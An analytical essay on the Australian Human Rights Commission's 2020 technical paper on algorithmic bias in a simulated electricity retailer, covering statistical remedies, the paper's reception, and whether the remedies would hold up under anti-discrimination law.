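The new term adds the same amount, c, to the z of every young person, rich or poor, but its effect on the predicted chance varies. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) gives an example in which a group term of 0.75 raises a chance of 0.90 to 0.95, but raises 0.50 to 0.68. The term therefore matters most for people near the threshold. It works like the lower threshold in Scenario 1, except that the model learns the adjustment from the data.

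The term cannot make income count *differently* for the two groups, because they still share the weight w. Suppose that a rise in income from a quarter to three-quarters of the scale takes an older person's chance of being profitable from 12% to 88%, but a young person's only from 50% to 73%. In terms of z, the rise is worth 4 for the older person and 1 for the young one. No single weight can produce both. One solution is to add another term:

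z = b + w × income + c × young + d × young × income

Income now has the weight w for older people and w + d for young people. Training a separate model for each age group lets the weight of every feature differ in this way.

The paper is unclear about which remedy produced its results. The text describes putting age back into the model, while the caption under the chart of results describes a separate model for each group, and the reported numbers are consistent with either. If income was the only other feature, as the diagram suggests, the choice may have made little difference to the decisions, because the shift c alone gives each age group its own income cut-off. With many features, separate models could differ much more from a single model that includes age.

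*Algorithmic Bias* (2025) gives a simulated example of the second remedy. A single model that had to ignore group membership fitted the larger of two groups. Separate models for the two groups were wrong about 10.9% of people in each group and found 50.3% and 50.9% of the positive cases.

A more complex model takes more computing time and is harder to interpret. It may also *overfit*, meaning it learns accidental patterns in the training records and makes worse predictions about new people. Splitting the data between separate models increases this risk, since each has fewer records to learn from. In Scenario 4, a separate model for young people would have had fewer than 100 records. Separate models can also give different answers to two applicants who are identical except for their age, which the applicant who misses out may find hard to accept.

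### When deleting an attribute helps

Lattimore and colleagues conclude from Scenario 5 that removing a protected attribute is rarely an effective way to reduce unfairness. "Rarely" is too strong, because removing the attribute reduced all three gaps in their own Scenario 2, and Höltgen and Oliver found considerable benefits in real data. They trained models with and without a protected attribute on two US census data sets and a Swiss one about unemployed people. Leaving the attribute out narrowed the selection gap by 15% to 80%, while accuracy fell by less than 1% and sometimes rose. The loss of accuracy is so small because most of the decisions that change are about people near the threshold, for whom the prediction was little better than a guess. However, Höltgen and Oliver compared only selection rates and accuracy, so their results do not show whether suitable people in each group fared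 better.

Removing gender or race from a model's data can also clearly cause harm. In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan, who both worked on the 2020 paper, simulate a company that chooses job applicants by gender and years of experience. The 2020 paper cites this example. Women are about a third of the applicants. Removing gender from the data reduces their share of those selected from 27% to 17%, and the model's accuracy from 77% to 74%. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes a similar effect in diabetes screening. A model without race and ethnicity would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened despite an expected benefit, and would screen about 9% of white patients despite an expected net cost.

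The effect of deleting an attribute depends on how the model was using it. In Scenario 2, the model marked women down because of a pattern that no longer held, so deleting sex removed false information. The model in Höltgen and Oliver's simplest example also marked women down. It used only education and sex to predict who earns at least $50,000 in New York, and it required a master's degree of women but only an associate's degree, a two-year qualification, of men. Removing sex lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 69.9%. Reid and O'Callaghan's model instead gave being male a *negative* weight, because suitable women in the data tended to have less experience than suitable men, so a year of experience meant something different for each. In Scenario 5, the same income similarly means something different at different ages, and including age lets the model account for that.

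The two scenarios also differ in how much the designers deleted. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses the term *suppression* for removing both an attribute and the features that correlate strongly with it. Lattimore and colleagues attempt this in Scenario 5 but not in Scenario 2, where they keep browsing history. Without it, the model would have had only salary, which is unrelated to sex in that simulation, so it would have selected men and women at almost the same rate, even with the old records. They did not report testing this. In real data, few useful features are completely unrelated to sex, and a company that deleted all the related ones might have little left to predict with.

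A company can find out which case applies by training the model with and without the attribute and comparing the results for each group, using recent labels it has reason to trust. To do this, it needs to collect its customers' sex and age even if the final model never uses them.

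## How the paper was received and how it fits discrimination law

The Commission and its partners launched the paper on 24 November 2020. In CSIRO's (2020) news release that day, Santow said companies should consider human rights whenever they use new technology to make important decisions. The partners had different priorities. Bill Simpson-Young of Gradient Institute stressed that companies can find algorithmic bias and act on it, preferably while a system is still in development. Jon Whittle of Data61 wanted technology professionals to be trained in ethics, and Erin Turner of CHOICE appealed to companies' interest in keeping customers' trust. Only Lauren Solomon of the Consumer Policy Research Centre called for effective enforcement.

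The trade press mostly repeated the release. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, added that the government's AI ethics principles were voluntary and that no AI regulator checked whether companies followed them. FST (2020), which covers financial technology, discussed what the paper might mean for mortgages, credit cards and insurance. But it reported that the simulated model discriminated against older people and so contravened the law. In the paper's age scenarios, suitable young people are the main group to lose out, and Lattimore and colleagues write only of a risk of contravening the law.

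FST reported on the paper alongside remarks that two data executives had made at an industry conference that month. Shameek Kundu of Standard Chartered thought bias was perhaps the most dangerous problem with AI, but called new legislation "premature", saying existing law had enough safeguards. Darren Klein of MLC Life noted that no regulations covered algorithms and wanted the industry to become accountable for them.

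In their article for The Conversation, Caetano and Simpson-Young argued that a biased model is bad for business because it sends good customers to competitors. They also thought such a model was easier to catch than a biased person, because it makes the same mistake every time and a government or consumer group can spot the pattern. That is true for anyone who can see thousands of decisions, but a rejected applicant sees only their own.

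### The checklist for businesses

The paper includes a checklist, which Lattimore and colleagues based on the five scenarios and do not present as complete. The checklist follows the stages of a project. While acquiring data, the company asks where its records came from, whether prejudice may have affected the labels, which protected attributes the records contain or reveal through proxies, and whether any group is too small. While designing the system, it asks what exactly the model predicts, whether a simple model would be enough, whether a person will oversee the decisions, and what explanations that person will get. While testing and monitoring the system, it compares groups on several fairness measures and asks whether the gaps were to be expected or are unreasonable.

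Two more questions express the law in terms an engineer can use. Will the system's output lead the company to treat people less favourably because of a protected attribute or a proxy for one? Will it impose an unreasonable requirement on them for the same reason? The first roughly describes direct discrimination and the second indirect discrimination. The company should then look for remedies, check the relevant legislation and get technical and legal advice.

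The checklist covers sensible concerns, but a company could work through it honestly and still miss bias. The retailer in Scenario 3 would miss the label bias unless it thought to examine its own call centre. The checklist also gives no figure for an unreasonable gap, and it omits the comparison, recommended elsewhere in the paper, with the company's current way of choosing customers.

Evidence that anyone used the paper is hard to find. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Annual Report 2020–2021* (2021) describes it as unique practical help for business but names no company that used it. Gradient Institute's case study names none either, though one would expect it to mention a success. Some companies may have used the checklist privately, since few would want to advertise that they were checking their own decisions for discrimination.

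### What the Commission did next

Four months after the launch, the Commission had decided that businesses needed more guidance than the paper gave. In *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*, Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021) summarise the paper in a chapter on equality and recommend that the government fund the Commission to write guidelines on how federal anti-discrimination law applies to decisions made with AI (Recommendation 18). They also suggest that the law itself may need reform to clarify when relying on a proxy, or on several factors that only together reveal someone's race or sex, counts as direct discrimination and when it counts as indirect, which the paper leaves open.

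Farthing and colleagues decided against a legal duty on private companies to let a person review AI decisions. One of their reasons was that people can already challenge discriminatory decisions in courts and tribunals. That reason is weak because the technical paper had explained why few people can do so.

Santow's emphasis changed between the two publications. In 2020 Santow relied on companies' own design and testing. In the foreword to the 2021 report, Santow still wrote that law could not be the only answer, but called for a modernised regulatory system and an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent body that would advise the government and help existing regulators build expertise. The Commission was still asking for that body two years later. In *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023), a submission to the United Nations, the Commission refers readers to the 2020 paper and argues for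 more regulation, partly because anti-discrimination law is difficult to apply to complex AI systems.

### What legal scholars made of it

There is little direct criticism of the simulation. The legal scholars who cite the paper use it as a technical example and argue about the law rather than the simulation.

Sheard (2022) mentions the paper in a footnote to *Employment Discrimination by Algorithm*, an article about hiring software, but the analysis there challenges the paper's assumption that the discrimination Acts apply to a model's decisions. The Acts prohibit conduct by a "person", which an algorithm is not, so Sheard suggests that the direct discrimination provisions may not cover its decisions and that attributing those decisions to the employer is legally awkward. Protection against proxies depends on whether an Act extends to characteristics associated with a protected attribute.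 The Sex Discrimination Act, for instance, covers characteristics that generally appertain to a person's sex, and a court would have to decide whether browsing history is one of them. Claims of indirect discrimination are possible in theory, but judges would need to understand complex systems. When Sheard wrote, no case about a discriminatory algorithm had come before the Australian courts.

Blackham, in *Setting the Framework for Accountability for Algorithmic Discrimination at Work*, is more hopeful that the existing concepts can be applied to algorithms. But Blackham wants employers to have a positive duty to promote equality, so that enforcement does not depend on individual complaints. Blackham cites the Commission's paper as a source on how algorithmic discrimination might affect Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

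### A legal test for the five scenarios

Lattimore and colleagues say that every scenario creates a risk of unlawful discrimination, but they do not analyse the law in detail. Holli Sargeant, one of the seven co-authors, had been on secondment to the Commission from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. She later took up the legal question with Magnusson in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2025). They analyse United Kingdom law, which they describe as very similar to Australia's, and argue that a gap between two groups has little legal significance until one knows whether it reflects a true difference between them or an error in the model.

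They start from the *estimation error*:

ε = p̂(y | x) − p(y | x_true)

In the retailer's case, p̂ is the model's predicted chance that an applicant will be profitable, based on the features the company has. The true chance, p, depends on everything that really matters, whether or not the company knows about it. *Conditional estimation parity* then requires that

E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l]

where E means the average, x_p is the protected attribute and x_l stands for the legitimate features, those the company has good reason to use, such as income. In words, among applicants who are alike in their legitimate features, the model must be wrong by the same average amount for every group. The legal aim, according to Sargeant and Magnusson, is to make the difference between the two sides as small as possible.

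Scenario 5, in which the model does not know people's ages, shows how this differs from treating everyone alike. Suppose that equal numbers of younger and older applicants earn $50,000 (the chances below are invented):

| Applicants earning $50,000 | Under 25 | Over 25 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being profitable | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Prediction without age | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Error without age | −0.20 | +0.20 |
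| Prediction with age | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Error with age | 0 | 0 |

The model without age gives both groups the same score and fails the test. The model with age gives them different scores and passes.

Scenario 1 also passes, because race affects profit there only through income, which the model uses as an input. The 25% gap in selection comes from a true difference in incomes.

Scenario 2 fails because the old records make the model underestimate women who are now as profitable as men. Scenario 4 very probably fails as well because the model turns away too many suitable young people, even though it selects young people more often than older ones.

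Scenario 3 is harder to classify, because the model's low predictions may come true if the call-centre staff stay prejudiced. Sargeant and Magnusson deal with such cases by separately comparing the outcome a company records with the one it cares about. If the mismatch is larger for one group, the recorded outcome is an unsuitable target and may be discriminatory. This fits Scenario 3 well, provided the outcome the company cares about is how profitable customers would be if staff treated them equally.

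The test is hard to apply in practice because no retailer knows its applicants' true chances, and Sargeant and Magnusson accept that measuring the error is difficult. Gradient Institute's simulator is an exception, since its designers wrote the rule that determines whether a fictional person is profitable. They could have calculated the average error for each group at each income, which would have distinguished Scenario 1 from the other scenarios more clearly than the three fairness measures do.

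Much also depends on which features count as legitimate. Sargeant and Magnusson discuss a Finnish case in which a bank refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system used his gender, age, first language and place of residence, but not his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman. Finland's discrimination tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a proper aim, but held that the bank had to assess the applicant himself and not rely only on statistics about people like him. It prohibited the practice. It added that age might be a legitimate factor for young people with little credit history, which is close to Scenario 4.

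Passing the test does not make a model lawful. Direct discrimination law forbids treating people less favourably because of certain attributes, even where the attribute predicts the outcome. Scenario 1 could still involve indirect discrimination, since a rule about income excludes a larger share of one racial group. Under the Racial Discrimination Act 1975, much would depend on whether the requirement is "not reasonable having regard to the circumstances of the case". The retailer would argue that income is closely related to paying bills, the applicant would argue that electricity is an essential service, and it is not obvious which argument would succeed.

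### Whether a lower threshold would be lawful

The remedy in Scenario 1, lowering the threshold for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants, changes how the company uses the model's predictions but not the predictions themselves, so it does not affect conditional estimation parity. Two people with the same score can then get different decisions because of their race, and Sargeant and Magnusson warn that treating the same prediction differently for different groups risks unlawful discrimination. On UK law, they quote the judge Lady Hale: however benign the motives, "the law admits of no defence".

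Australian law is more accommodating, because the Racial Discrimination Act exempts special measures. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guidelines to understanding 'Special measures' in the Racial Discrimination Act 1975 (Cth)* (2011), which are not legally binding, derive five conditions from court decisions:

- The measure gives people a benefit.
- Those people belong to a group defined by race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin.
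- Its sole purpose is to secure the group's advancement, so that members can enjoy their human rights equally.
- It is necessary for that purpose.
- It has not yet achieved its aim, and it stops when it does.

The benefit is less certain than it looks, because most of the extra contracts in Scenario 1 go to customers who turn out to be unprofitable. The retailer's case would be much stronger if it committed to cancelling the debts of customers who could not pay.

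Anyone designing a measure to help a group should also consult that group. In *Gerhardy v Brown* (1985), Justice Brennan of the High Court wrote that the beneficiaries' wishes were very important, "perhaps essential", and that a benefit does not advance people who do not want it. Later courts have called consultation highly desirable but have not made it compulsory. The paper's checklist mentions external stakeholders but not the group that a measure is meant to help.

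To meet the second condition, the retailer would need to know who is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Lowering the threshold for certain postcodes would be easier, but it would miss some members of the group and help many people outside it.

A company could have difficulty meeting the sole purpose requirement. A retailer that lowered its threshold to win customers or improve its reputation would have mixed motives. However, the courts do not require proof that a measure will work, only that one can reasonably consider it appropriate and adapted to its purpose.

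Necessity requires recent and reliable evidence of the disadvantage and a demonstrable link between it and the measure. The figures on financial stress that Lattimore and colleagues cite would help to show the disadvantage, but the simulation would not, because its customers are fictional. An opponent could also ask why the retailer did not make the same offer to everyone on a low income, which would reach many of the same people without using race. Someone would also have to review the threshold regularly and remove it once it was no longer needed, which is easy to forget when the rule is one number in a piece of software.

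The closest precedent in the guidelines is *Bruch v Commonwealth*. A non-Indigenous student complained that he could not claim rental assistance under ABSTUDY, a scheme for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander students, and the court held that the assistance was a special measure. That was a government programme with a clear educational aim, but private companies can use special measures too. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Targeted recruitment of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people* (2015) explains how. However, employers in New South Wales must first apply for an exemption, according to AHRI's *3 things you might not know about Indigenous employment*.

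A lower threshold could probably qualify if the retailer consulted the community, protected customers from debt and set a review date. A retailer that lowered the threshold without taking these steps would be taking a considerable risk.

Collecting newer records or more of them, as in Scenarios 2 and 4, needs no exemption, because the company is only trying to make accurate predictions for everyone. But the retrained model in Scenario 2 still puts a small negative weight on being female. A cautious company would test whether it could now drop sex from the model without losing much accuracy.

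In Scenario 3 the safest course is to correct the labels and then apply one threshold to everyone. A separate threshold for south-east Asian applicants fits poorly as a special measure, because it would aim to make decisions more accurate rather than to advance the group. The company could still argue that it was only removing a penalty that its own staff had created.

Scenario 5 is the most awkward because putting age back makes the model more accurate, but an older applicant on $55,000 may lose an offer that a younger one on the same income would get. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that a model designed for an under-represented age group may fall within the Age Discrimination Act's exemption for measures that reduce a disadvantage. But the young people's disadvantage here came from the company's decision to delete their ages, not from their position in society. They also note that insurers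 and superannuation funds may sometimes rely on actuarial data to treat people differently. An electricity retailer is neither, so putting age back may be one of the harder remedies to defend in court, even though it is the easiest to defend statistically.

### Testing and disclosure since the paper

In September 2024 the Australian Government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards. It did not adopt them in its National AI Plan of December 2025, relying mainly on existing laws and regulators instead. Under that approach, a retailer has good legal reasons to test for bias but no general duty to do so. Sargeant and Magnusson expect that a court faced with a biased model would examine what the company had done to test and correct it, so a company that had never tested its model would be in a weak position.

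Sheard pointed out in 2022 that employers did not have to tell applicants that an algorithm was assessing them. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 requires organisations to describe automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The Act's examples include decisions that affect access to a significant service, which plausibly covers a competitive electricity contract. Organisations must state what kinds of information these programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or help to make.

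A woman turned down by the retailer in Scenario 2 could then find out that it used browsing history. She would not learn that browsing history had counted against her, or that men with her salary had received offers, because the duty covers kinds of decisions, not the reasons for an individual decision. Gradient Institute quotes Santow as saying that Australians "should be told when AI is used in decisions that affect them". A general statement in a privacy policy only partly achieves this, since few people read the policy before they apply for electricity.
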